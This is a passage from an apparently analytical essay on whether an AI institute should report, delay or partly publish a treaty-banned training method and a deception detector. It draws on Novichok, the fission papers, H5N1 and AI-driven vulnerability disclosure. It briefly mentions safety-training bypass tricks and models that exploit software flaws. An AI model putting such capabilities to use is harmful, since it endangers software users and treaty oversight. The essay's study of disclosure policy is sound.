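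Critics have made two main objections to the argument. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online reply, objects that people wrongly assume the curse affects every kind of agent, when agents who understand their own fallibility would act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues accept much of this but doubt that real people can do the necessary calculations. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that, historically, many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that some extra rebellion did good.

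The unilateralist's curse applies to anyone who can spoil a joint effort alone, so it can count against hiding a finding as well as against publishing one. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a veto in the UN Security Council. A complete register of restricted methods would be vulnerable in the same way, because one silent laboratory would leave a gap. If ten laboratories each hold a different restricted method, and each has a 10% chance of hiding it, the authority has only a 35% chance of knowing about all ten.

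### What AI companies keep back

Companies already withhold AI research, although no treaty requires them to. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. This includes research that makes language models more efficient, so it would cover the hypothetical institute's method. But Anthropic uses this research to build and improve its own models, which its safety researchers then study.

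This is private use, though lawful and openly declared. The stated motive may well be sincere, and Anthropic says it reserved the first version of Claude for safety research before deploying the model commercially. Yet withholding an efficient training method also protects a company from its competitors. If a treaty banned the method, a company that kept this policy would be using a banned capability every day.

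Commercial motives are more prominent in accounts of Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had begun vetting papers more strictly. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the scientists said the changes were meant to protect the company's lead. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the laboratory held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's. Fear of spreading a dangerous capability would not readily explain hiding a poor test result. Both articles rely on the Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate each other.

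*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), an online essay, gathers what is known about several companies. It cites the same report for a six-month embargo on "strategic" DeepMind papers about generative AI. The essay suggests that ordinary causes, such as a lack of time to write papers, probably explain most unpublished safety work. It also lists reasons a company might have for hoarding such work:

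- It could market itself as the only safe laboratory.
- It could be ready for stricter regulation before its competitors.
- It could avoid criticism for not adopting a safety technique that it had discovered but found too expensive.
- It could avoid drawing attention to a problem that it hadn't solved.

The essay accepts that companies should sometimes stay silent, for example when interpretability research reveals how to optimise a model. The institute is in almost exactly that situation. The essay also notes that a company might withhold such a result partly to keep the improvement for itself.

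The essay's evidence from employees is mixed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he thought he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. Two Anthropic researchers said they had considerable freedom to publish, limited by the effort involved and by case-by-case judgements. These are a few people's recollections, and parts of the essay are explicitly speculative.

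Secrecy between companies may also be weaker than their policies suggest. A former OpenAI employee told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which could help laboratories in the same city. Companies also share some information deliberately. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The author welcomes the agreement but couldn't establish how binding it is. Under a treaty, companies that shared a banned method with one another but not with the authority would still be suppressing it, and more of them would have it.

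A company can also share its plans with more people without making them public. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in 2026, Anthropic says it gives the unredacted version to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. This lets more people notice if the public version is misleading. But the document covers goals, not restricted findings, and all these readers have ties to the company.

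Withholding safety research has drawbacks even when the motive is good, because other companies go without the technique and outside researchers may spend months repeating work they don't know about. The essay also lists two possible benefits. A company that can't borrow another's results has to invest in its own safety team. And if it makes a public mistake that the hidden technique would have prevented, the embarrassment may raise awareness and add to the pressure to improve, provided the mistake isn't catastrophic.

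### Novichok and the chemical weapons treaty

Governments have already tried keeping a dangerous discovery out of a treaty's lists. From the 1970s, Soviet scientists secretly developed several families of nerve agents, now known as Novichoks. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not raise them in the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They feared that doing so would expose their intelligence sources and help other countries make the agents. The convention therefore opened for signature in 1993 without Novichoks on Schedule 1, its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals.

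Using a Novichok as a weapon was still illegal, because the convention bans using any chemical's toxicity to harm people on purpose. But its lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine much of what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Inspectors may therefore have no particular reason to look for something that a treaty prohibits only in general terms.

The secret then came out in stages. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, described the agents in a book, and by 2009 their structures were public. The schedules stayed the same, and according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took up the matter only after somebody had used one of the agents.

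On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. The poison also injured his daughter and two police officers. In late June, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Sturgess sprayed it on her wrists and died in early July. Britain accused Russia of the attack and of failing for many years to declare its weapons programmes. Russia denied both accusations and said it had never made the agents. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed that Britain had identified the chemical correctly.

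Members then moved fairly quickly, given how divided they were. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia made a rival proposal a month later. The OPCW's Executive Council backed the first and declined to recommend the second, so Russia objected. This sent both proposals to the annual conference of all members. Russia dropped a disputed part of its text, and the conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019. The changes, the first since the convention came into force in 1997, took effect on 7 June 2020.

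Silence may have slowed the spread of Novichoks, but nobody can say by how much. Until Mirzayanov's book came out, a government that wanted them would have had to do the research itself, steal it or recruit someone who knew it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* warns that other countries may still be interested. But Western secrecy could not keep the agents from the state that had invented them, which Britain blamed for the attack. After the book was published, silence protected very little, yet the schedules went unchanged for another ten years.

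The harm to oversight is clearer, though easy to exaggerate. If the agents had been on Schedule 1 from the start, members would have had to declare most facilities that made them, and inspectors could have prepared to test for them two decades earlier. Russia might have declared nothing anyway. Listing an agent makes a false declaration riskier, but it doesn't prevent false declarations or use. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in another Novichok attack in August 2020, two months after the amendment took effect.

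The governments of 1993 also had a better reason to stay silent than an AI institute would. Schedule 1 is public, so they could not add the agents without disclosing them. An AI authority can lower a computation threshold without explaining the method that made this necessary. The list of approved techniques in MIRI's draft would also exclude a secret method without naming it. A sudden cut in the threshold would still suggest that somebody had found a way to use much less computation, but it would reveal far less than a published chemical formula.

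### Thresholds, suspicion and trust

An authority that doesn't know about the institute's method will leave its threshold too high. Secrecy can also lead an authority to set the threshold too low, because it can't tell which methods exist. If it wrongly suspects that a hidden method cuts the compute needed by a factor of five, it may lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 2×10²³ FLOP and stop harmless projects between the two limits, including honest developers' work on medical or scientific models.

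The authority would also lose track of how fast the field is moving. Outside estimates of algorithmic progress, such as a threefold gain each year, rely on published models and results. The more laboratories hide, the slower progress appears, and the longer officials are likely to wait before adjusting the limits again. Inspectors would not know what to look for in a developer's code.

If one laboratory is caught suppressing a finding, officials have reason to be more suspicious of every other laboratory. Suppose the authority thinks it equally likely that 5% of laboratories hide restricted methods or that 40% do. It inspects one laboratory at random and finds a hidden method. It should now think there is an 89% chance that the 40% figure is correct, and the probability it assigns to the next laboratory hiding something should rise from 22.5% to 36%. If the method came to light through a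 leak, the authority should draw a weaker conclusion, since only laboratories with something to hide can produce such a leak. Officials under political pressure may not make that allowance.

Even late disclosure can damage trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) describes an August 2025 complaint that the company had delayed its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An institute that had hidden a banned method would have to justify a far more serious omission.

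A leak would also make an institute's innocent actions look suspicious. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. Officially, the demolition followed the destruction of Russia's declared chemical weapons, which the OPCW had supervised. But as Costanzi and Koblentz observe, the new rules don't require members to declare dismantled sites, so Russia would not have to declare this one if the demolition was complete by June 2020. An institute that deleted its files soon after a leak would face the same suspicion, even if it only wanted to keep the method from spreading further.

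## Delaying publication

An institute that has reported its finding to the treaty authority may still hope to publish it. If it chooses to delay publication, it should agree on the terms with the authority at the start, because both sides will later have reasons to interpret them in their own favour.

### The terms of a delay

The delay period could start when the researchers make the discovery, when they report it or when a journal accepts their paper. The date of the report is the safest choice because the authority can confirm it, and because an institute that wants to publish soon then has a reason to report soon.

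During the delay, the institute's team and a few of the authority's reviewers need to know the method. Some developers might also receive the deception detector under managed access, in which vetted people get withheld details under agreed conditions.

Several kinds of event could end the delay:

| What ends the delay | Example for the training method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Two years have passed since the report | The method may be as dangerous as on the first day |
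| A defence | The authority has lowered its computation thresholds | Nobody may ever finish the defence |
| Publication elsewhere | Another group prints the same method | The group keenest to publish decides for everyone |
| A change in the ban | The authority reclassifies the method | This may take decades |

Under MIRI's draft, only the change in the ban would make it legal to publish a Banned method. The other events could at most require the authority to reconsider the case. If another group publishes the method and the institute responds by releasing its own paper, the institute confirms to every reader that the method works.

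Someone also has to decide whether to extend a delay. An institute that can do so on its own might use extensions to keep an advantage over its rivals. The authority might extend every delay because it would be blamed for a harmful release. A reasonable compromise would be to let the authority extend a delay once, for a fixed period and with written reasons, and have people outside the authority decide any further requests.

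Researchers will accept a delay more readily if they keep the credit for the discovery. A journal or the authority can hold a dated copy of the paper, or the institute can publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, which it can later use to prove what it knew and when.

### Why deadlines suit software

Computer security has the most practice with delays. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maintainer privately and allows a fixed period to fix it before publishing the details. The usual period is 90 days, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that reviews the evidence on AI and software flaws.

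The deadline pressures a company that might otherwise ignore the report. If the company releases a patch in time, publication mostly endangers users who haven't installed it, and Anthropic describes a convention of waiting about 45 more days to let them install it. If the company misses the deadline, users at least learn that they are exposed and can sometimes protect themselves by switching off the faulty feature.

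No one can patch a training method that cuts computation to a fifth, as a maintainer can patch a software flaw. The nearest equivalent is to lower the treaty's computation threshold, which binds only developers who obey the treaty. Someone training in secret on 16 chips would save as much computation whether the paper was published today or in five years. A publication deadline might prompt the authority to adjust its thresholds sooner, but on that date the method would still be useful to anyone evading them and would still be banned.

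The date should trigger a review of such a method, not its release. A fixed release date would suit other safety findings, such as a trick that makes one company's model ignore its safety training, because the company could retrain the model and the trick would then be of little use.

### How long a secret might last

The value of any delay depends on how soon someone else finds the same thing. If rediscovery occurs at a constant rate λ, a secret survives for a time D with probability

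e^(−λD)

At λ = 0.5 a year, the average wait for a rediscovery is two years, and the chance that the finding stays secret through a one-year delay is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If thirty people have read the finding and each has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, the total rate rises to about 0.8 a year and the chance of secrecy falls to 45%.

The institute then has to compare the safety gained with the harm of others lacking the finding. Suppose that each year in which nobody else has the method prevents 2 units of harm, and that each year in which other developers lack the detector causes 1 unit. Suppose also that a group that rediscovers the method uses it in secret. The protection then ends, but other developers still lack the detector. With λ at 0.5 and these invented figures, the results are:

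| Length of delay | Chance the secret survives | Average protected time | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 0.79 years | 1.57 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 years | 37% | 1.26 years | 2.53 | 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 years | 22% | 1.55 years | 3.11 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 4 years | 14% | 1.73 years | 3.46 | 4 | −0.54 |

The best delay is about 17 months. By then the finding has a 50% chance of still being secret, so delaying another month would prevent no more harm than it causes. If λ were 2 a year, the best delay would be about four months.

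The answer changes if those who rediscover the finding publish it. Their publication ends both the protection that delay provides and the harm it causes, so until then another month of delay still prevents twice as much harm as it causes. Rediscovery is a reason to end the delay early only if the rediscoverers keep the finding secret, in which case the institute doesn't know they have it.

The two rates of harm would also change during the delay. Once the authority has lowered its thresholds, secrecy prevents less harm. If the harm it prevents dropped from 2 units a year to 0.5, each further month of delay would do more harm than good, and the institute would have a strong case for asking the authority to allow release.

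Nobody has measured the rate λ for AI training methods, and it probably isn't constant. A treaty ban on the search would lower it, while a public hint that a large saving exists would raise it.

### Who is delayed

Withholding something slows only the people who have no other way to get it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a welfare model that applies this point to open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. The model compares four policies:

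- keeping access under the developer's control
- giving selected defenders a head start before public release
- releasing the weights at once with safeguards
- releasing them at once with few restrictions.

Commey's paper considers three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and scattered defenders. It assumes that while the developer withholds the AI model, each group independently finds a substitute at its own constant rate, by building one, stealing one or using a foreign release. It also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless. The probability that a group with rate λ still lacks a substitute after time t is e^(−λt), which is also how much releasing the model then would raise the group's chance of having the capability. The next table applies the paper's illustrative rates over one year.

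| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Has a substitute after one year | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Scattered defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 percentage points |

Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do, because it then holds defenders back more. If defenders find substitutes faster, release helps adversaries more. In one of Commey's examples, where adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders.

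Release may be the wrong choice even when defenders gain more from it than attackers. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly the full capability, and nobody can recall a downloaded model. With Commey's illustrative figures, the best policy was a 1.72-year head start for defenders, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. But Commey's model capped the head start at two years, and Commey presents the inputs as assumptions, not measurements. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, release with safeguards was best 43.6% of the time, the head start 31.3%, controlled access 18.3% and release with few restrictions 6.8%. Controlled access's share varied between 7.7% and 32.3% depending on the width of the input range, so these percentages are weak evidence of which policy is best in reality.

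The part of the model most useful to the institute concerns the head start, which works only if defenders finish their protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the planned release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the window lasts for a time τ, the probability is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In this case, the authority is the defender and the lower threshold is the protection, with λ at 0.5 and a one-year delay. If the authority takes three months on average (μ = 4), it has an 88% chance of putting the lower threshold in place before anyone rediscovers the method. If it takes two years on average (μ = 0.5), the probability falls to 32%. With a slow authority, the delay would lose most of its benefit even if the institute kept the method secret.

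The rest of the model applies less well to research findings. Opportunistic attackers would gain less from the institute's paper than from a released AI model, because using the paper takes skill and computers. Defenders outside the authority mostly need the detector, not the training method, whereas releasing an AI model provides both together. Restriction would also delay the wrong people under a treaty, because the treaty would slow law-abiding groups more than it would slow a secret government project.

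### The fission papers

The best-known publication delay in physics involved research on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues abroad not to publish their fission results because Germany might use them to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. In 1940, with the war going badly for the Allies, American physicists were more willing to withhold results. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission, and authors voluntarily held back the sensitive ones.

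The journals protected the authors' credit. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and two colleagues sent the *Physical Review* a letter reporting a new element, later named plutonium. The journal printed it in 1946 with the original date of receipt and a note that the authors had withheld it until the end of the war. McMillan and Seaborg shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

The delay had no fixed end date and lasted until after the war. By then the United States had used two atomic bombs and published an official outline of how it made them, so these papers revealed much less than they would have in 1941.

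Withholding research can itself reveal that the work is sensitive. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery about fission that he had helped make in 1940. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin that April. The Soviet government restarted its uranium research in September, but it already had reports from spies in Britain, so the letter may have made little difference.

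Flerov could draw his conclusion because papers in a busy field had suddenly stopped appearing. A rival would learn almost nothing from one missing paper on deception detectors. Under a treaty that bans publication, a lack of papers on training methods would be normal, though an entire interpretability team that stopped publishing might still attract attention.

Historians also disagree about whether the delay held back Germany. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that very pure graphite could work in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded the group not to publish. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that was less pure than he thought and concluded that it would not work. Germany relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Some historians think the American paper would have exposed Bothe's mistake and given Germany a much easier route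 to a reactor. Others think it would have helped Germany little, since German officials had heard from another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, that impurities were to blame, and chose heavy water because purifying graphite seemed too expensive.

Even on the more favourable account, the delay worked because a rival happened to make an error that the paper would have corrected, and nobody in New York could have foreseen that.

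### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that a bacterium from an infant with botulism seemed to produce a new type of botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins might not treat. They withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until an effective treatment was available.

The delay was to last until there was a defence. That condition suited the danger, and outsiders could tell when it had been met. The authors also kept their credit, because the journal had already published the discovery.

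By mid-2015 federal scientists had published the sequence, along with tests in which an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. The toxin turned out to be a hybrid of two known types, and the danger was smaller than the authors had feared.

The researchers' caution was reasonable given what they knew, since wrongly publishing the sequence could have cost lives. But withholding it made it harder for other laboratories to check whether the toxin was new. An institute that delays a finding because it fears the consequences should therefore let a few outside experts check immediately whether the fear is justified. For example, if a fivefold saving disappeared in larger models, the authority would want to know within weeks.

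### The flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

The 90-day norm in software assumes that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Older data mostly support this. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) summarises a RAND study in which outsiders rediscovered 5.7% of secretly held flaws a year, or a λ of about 0.06 in the survival model. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk of rediscovery in the first 90 days below 1%, but warns that the dataset was small and missed flaws that a rival found and kept secret, because it counted only those that became public.

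*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rediscovery rates in widely studied software, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones, with an overall rate of 12.7%. For these two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. If AI methods follow a similar pattern, the risk of rediscovery is highest in the first weeks of a delay, and a method still secret after that is less likely to be rediscovered than a constant rate would suggest.

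AI has since weakened that assumption. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected large American firms, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could search their own code first. Anthropic also used the model to look for flaws in open-source software.

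By then maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, were already seeing more collisions. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who said that reports to the Linux kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. He said that two different people now reported the same flaw every day, which had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed the duplicates on different people "finding the same things with the same tools" (*AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*, Linux Pro Magazine). Neither account gives a collision rate, but shared tools are a good reason to expect one higher than 5.7% a year.

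Some delays ended early. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a researcher who reported a serious Linux flaw under an embargo until 12 May 2026. On 7 May another developer, who did not know about the embargo and had not used AI, revealed the flaw after spotting it in a public code change, so the first researcher had to publish before the repairs were ready. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language used to build websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Lbath and colleagues add that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

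Repairs have lagged behind reports. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, or 12%. Outside checking before a report is sent seems to make a repair more likely. Lbath and colleagues calculate that maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that an outside security firm had checked first, compared with 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly, although the two groups may also have differed in severity and age.

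The large firms in Project Glasswing did better. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared them with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access to the model. The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and repaired flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but much of that fall reflects the increase in disclosures, since the number exploited did not change. This is decent evidence that the extra disclosures did no visible harm, and weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. The comparison is also limited because Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules.

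A head start therefore seems to have helped firms that owned the code and had staff to repair it. Smaller projects received warnings faster than they could act on them. A treaty authority with too few experts to recalculate its thresholds would have the same problem.

Anthropic has responded to the faster pace with shorter delays. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90-day deadline for flaws reported before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, the target is 30 days for the most serious and 45 days for the rest. Shorter deadlines make sense if rediscovery is now common, but repairs will often take longer than these targets. In a sample of cases from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, Lbath and colleagues found that the median repair took between 96 and 119 days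 in every year since 2016. Chrome's developers, by contrast, took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose discovery was credited to AI.

### Extensions and trust

People outside an institute can't see whether it is using a delay well, so they judge it by whether it keeps to its own terms. Early criticism of Anthropic's programme shows how easily doubts arise. Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without any details appearing, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an undated post written about three weeks after the company launched its public ledger of flaws. He also found the deadline hard to determine, because the policy gave 90 days, a further 45 after a repair, a possible 14-day extension and a general right to adjust the dates. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, so he has a commercial interest in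 prompt disclosure, but anyone could check his count.

While the Glasswing partners' findings were secret, outsiders also had little evidence for testing the claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that the partners first had to keep their findings inside the programme, and that Anthropic changed the rule in May to let them share what they found. According to Tech Brew, the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality.

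The ledger limits what Anthropic can quietly change. It lists codes for findings that the company has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) promises never to remove those codes. When three of the totals fell in November, the company explained that it had found duplicates and had withdrawn some findings. The ledger is a weaker check on findings that Anthropic withdraws before revealing them. Those entries show only a code and a date, so a reader can't tell a harmless duplicate from something the company preferred to hide.

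Refusing every extension can also damage trust. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Microsoft's Windows when its 90-day deadline expired, two days before Microsoft's planned repair. Microsoft had asked Google to wait, and complained publicly when it didn't. A month later Google added a 14-day grace period for companies with a repair on the way. Anthropic's current policy allows the same 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. An extension like this does little damage to trust because it is short and tied to a repair whose release everyone can see.

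Delaying publication of a banned training method has no such natural limit, because the reason for withholding it this year will usually still apply next year. If the authority reviewed delayed findings annually and extended nine in ten of them each time, the average finding would stay secret for ten years, and 59% would still be secret after five reviews. Even if each decision were sensible, researchers would learn that delayed findings are usually never published. Some would then publish without asking, or stop reporting their findings.

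The authority could avoid much of this by linking each extension to work that someone can check. Commey recommends tying a head start for defenders to milestones such as tested repairs. Here, the milestone could be a recalculated threshold or a finished test of the method on larger models. The authority would have a poor case for another year if it had not started that work. If it expects to withhold a method for as long as the ban lasts, it should say so at the first review, so that the institute can stop planning for a release and ask for a licence to continue its safety work in private.

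## Publishing part of the finding

An institute that may wait years for permission to publish its full analysis can sometimes publish part of it now. It first has to work out which parts its readers need and which parts would reveal the capability.

### The parts of a paper

Most research papers contain a claim, the evidence for it, the method, and the code or data needed to repeat the work, and different readers need different parts.

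| Reader | Claim | Evidence | Method | Code or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other safety researchers | Needed | Needed | Needed to build on the work | Saves time |
| Policymakers | Needed | A summary they can trust | Rarely needed | Not needed |
| Reviewers | Needed | Needed in full | Needed | Needed to repeat the tests |
| Someone seeking the capability | Shows that it is possible | Shows how large the gain is | Needed | Lets less skilled people use it |

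Policymakers are the easiest readers to serve. A government deciding whether to make developers use a deception detector needs to know its error rates and cost, and needs some reason to trust those figures. Reviewers need the whole paper, but they are few and can read it under supervision. The method is the difficult part to publish because both safety researchers and people seeking the capability want it.

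The hypothetical institute claims in its paper that its detector catches deceptive answers and that its training method cuts computation to a fifth. The institute could publish the first claim with the detector's error rates, the test questions and the names of the models tested. It would withhold everything about the second.

Even the evidence for the first claim needs editing. A chart of how well the detector works at each stage of a model's training would also show when the model learned the facts in question, which is part of the restricted analysis. The detector itself is harder to publish safely. A developer could run it without understanding it, but the file would show which components hold what the model represents as true, and a skilled engineer might reconstruct the restricted analysis from that.

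The division fails when a developer trains a new model. The new model will store its knowledge differently, so someone has to rebuild the detector, which requires the restricted analysis. The institute could rebuild it for each developer, which might work for five developers but not for fifty.

### Proposed disclosure levels

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for AI safety research. The last column shows how they apply to the institute.

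| Level | What the researchers release | The institute's paper |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where lawful, tests and overall results | The detector's error rates and test questions |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without the details that would pass on a capability | The paper without its analysis of training |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders under agreed terms | The detector itself |
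| L3, delayed release | The finding's existence and the reason for withholding it now, the rest once the risk has fallen | The analysis, if the treaty authority ever allows it |

Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. L2 limits who may read something and L3 limits when, so the levels don't form a single scale, and an institute could use both for the same material.

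At L3, researchers announce a finding before they release its details. This lets other people ask about the finding, object to the secrecy and notice if the details are never released, which they couldn't do if the finding were suppressed. But an announcement can also be a hint, and the institute's would be a strong one if it mentioned training costs.

Navaie also proposes that a committee decide each case, including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. It would record who might misuse the material, how likely and how serious that would be, whether redaction or controlled access would help, which level applies, and when to review the decision. The committee should not approve the restriction if any of these were missing from the record. A public log would list the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who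 signed. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half of the committee hearing the challenge would have to be new members.

Naming the members gives them a reason to be careful, and the required record makes it harder to withhold an embarrassing result by vaguely claiming it is dangerous. The weak point is the lead researcher's membership, since that person may want to publish for credit or withhold for advantage. Navaie tested a related scoring system on eight published papers, and the raters mostly agreed, so people can apply the scores consistently, but this doesn't show that the disclosure levels keep anything safe.

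### The H5N1 dispute

In 2011 the American government tried to get two journals to publish a dangerous finding but leave out the method. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infects people, but by May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases, 357 of them fatal. Gottron and Shea (2012), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, note that the NIH did not realise the results could be misused until the teams had submitted their papers, Fouchier to *Science* and Kawaoka to *Nature*.

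The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The government passed on the board's advice as a request, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal power over the journals.

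*Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) reprints a statement in which the board's members explained their reasons. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread easily between mammals. Once governments knew that it could, they would be able to prepare without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

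The plan depended on a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The government promised to set one up, and the editors of both journals reserved judgement until they could see it. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* quotes the board's chair, Paul Keim, as saying that working out how to distribute the details was "not our job". John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had concluded about five years earlier that the government would need such a system, and said his team had told the board so. *The Fight over Flu*, a comment in *Nature*, asked who would choose the people to receive the details and who would check that they didn't share them.

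Nobody built the system for sharing the redacted details confidentially. At a WHO meeting in February 2012, 22 participants, including both lead researchers and people from countries where H5N1 was circulating, concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. Some of them saw no practical way to share the details with scattered laboratories and still keep them confidential. They also thought that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out the missing details, because the teams had used familiar methods.

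Export law was another obstacle. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that basic research is normally exempt from controls on exporting technology that could be used for weapons, but only while researchers share it openly. When the two teams agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption. Foreign experts at the board's next meeting could read the revised papers only under special export licences and on paper copies they had to return. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said officials told the board that legal and security problems had ruled out a sharing system. That seemed to leave a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

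At the end of March the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons of both the majority and the minority. CIDRAP's *Nature calls for publishing full H5N1 studies, pending safety review* (2012) reports that the editors of *Nature* had already supported full publication in February.

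| Party | Position in 2012 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Board majority | Publish both papers | The details would not enable misuse soon and could help laboratories watch for dangerous strains |
| Board minority | Withhold Fouchier's paper | The details would directly help someone make a dangerous virus, and monitoring laboratories could not use them soon |
| WHO meeting | Publish both in full, after a safety review and a plan for explaining the work to the public | Health officials needed the results urgently |
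| Editors of *Nature* | Publish both in full, after a safety review | Withholding the details seemed the greater risk to health |
| Editors of *Science* | Support an international system for sharing details too dangerous to publish | Some readers would have a genuine need to know |

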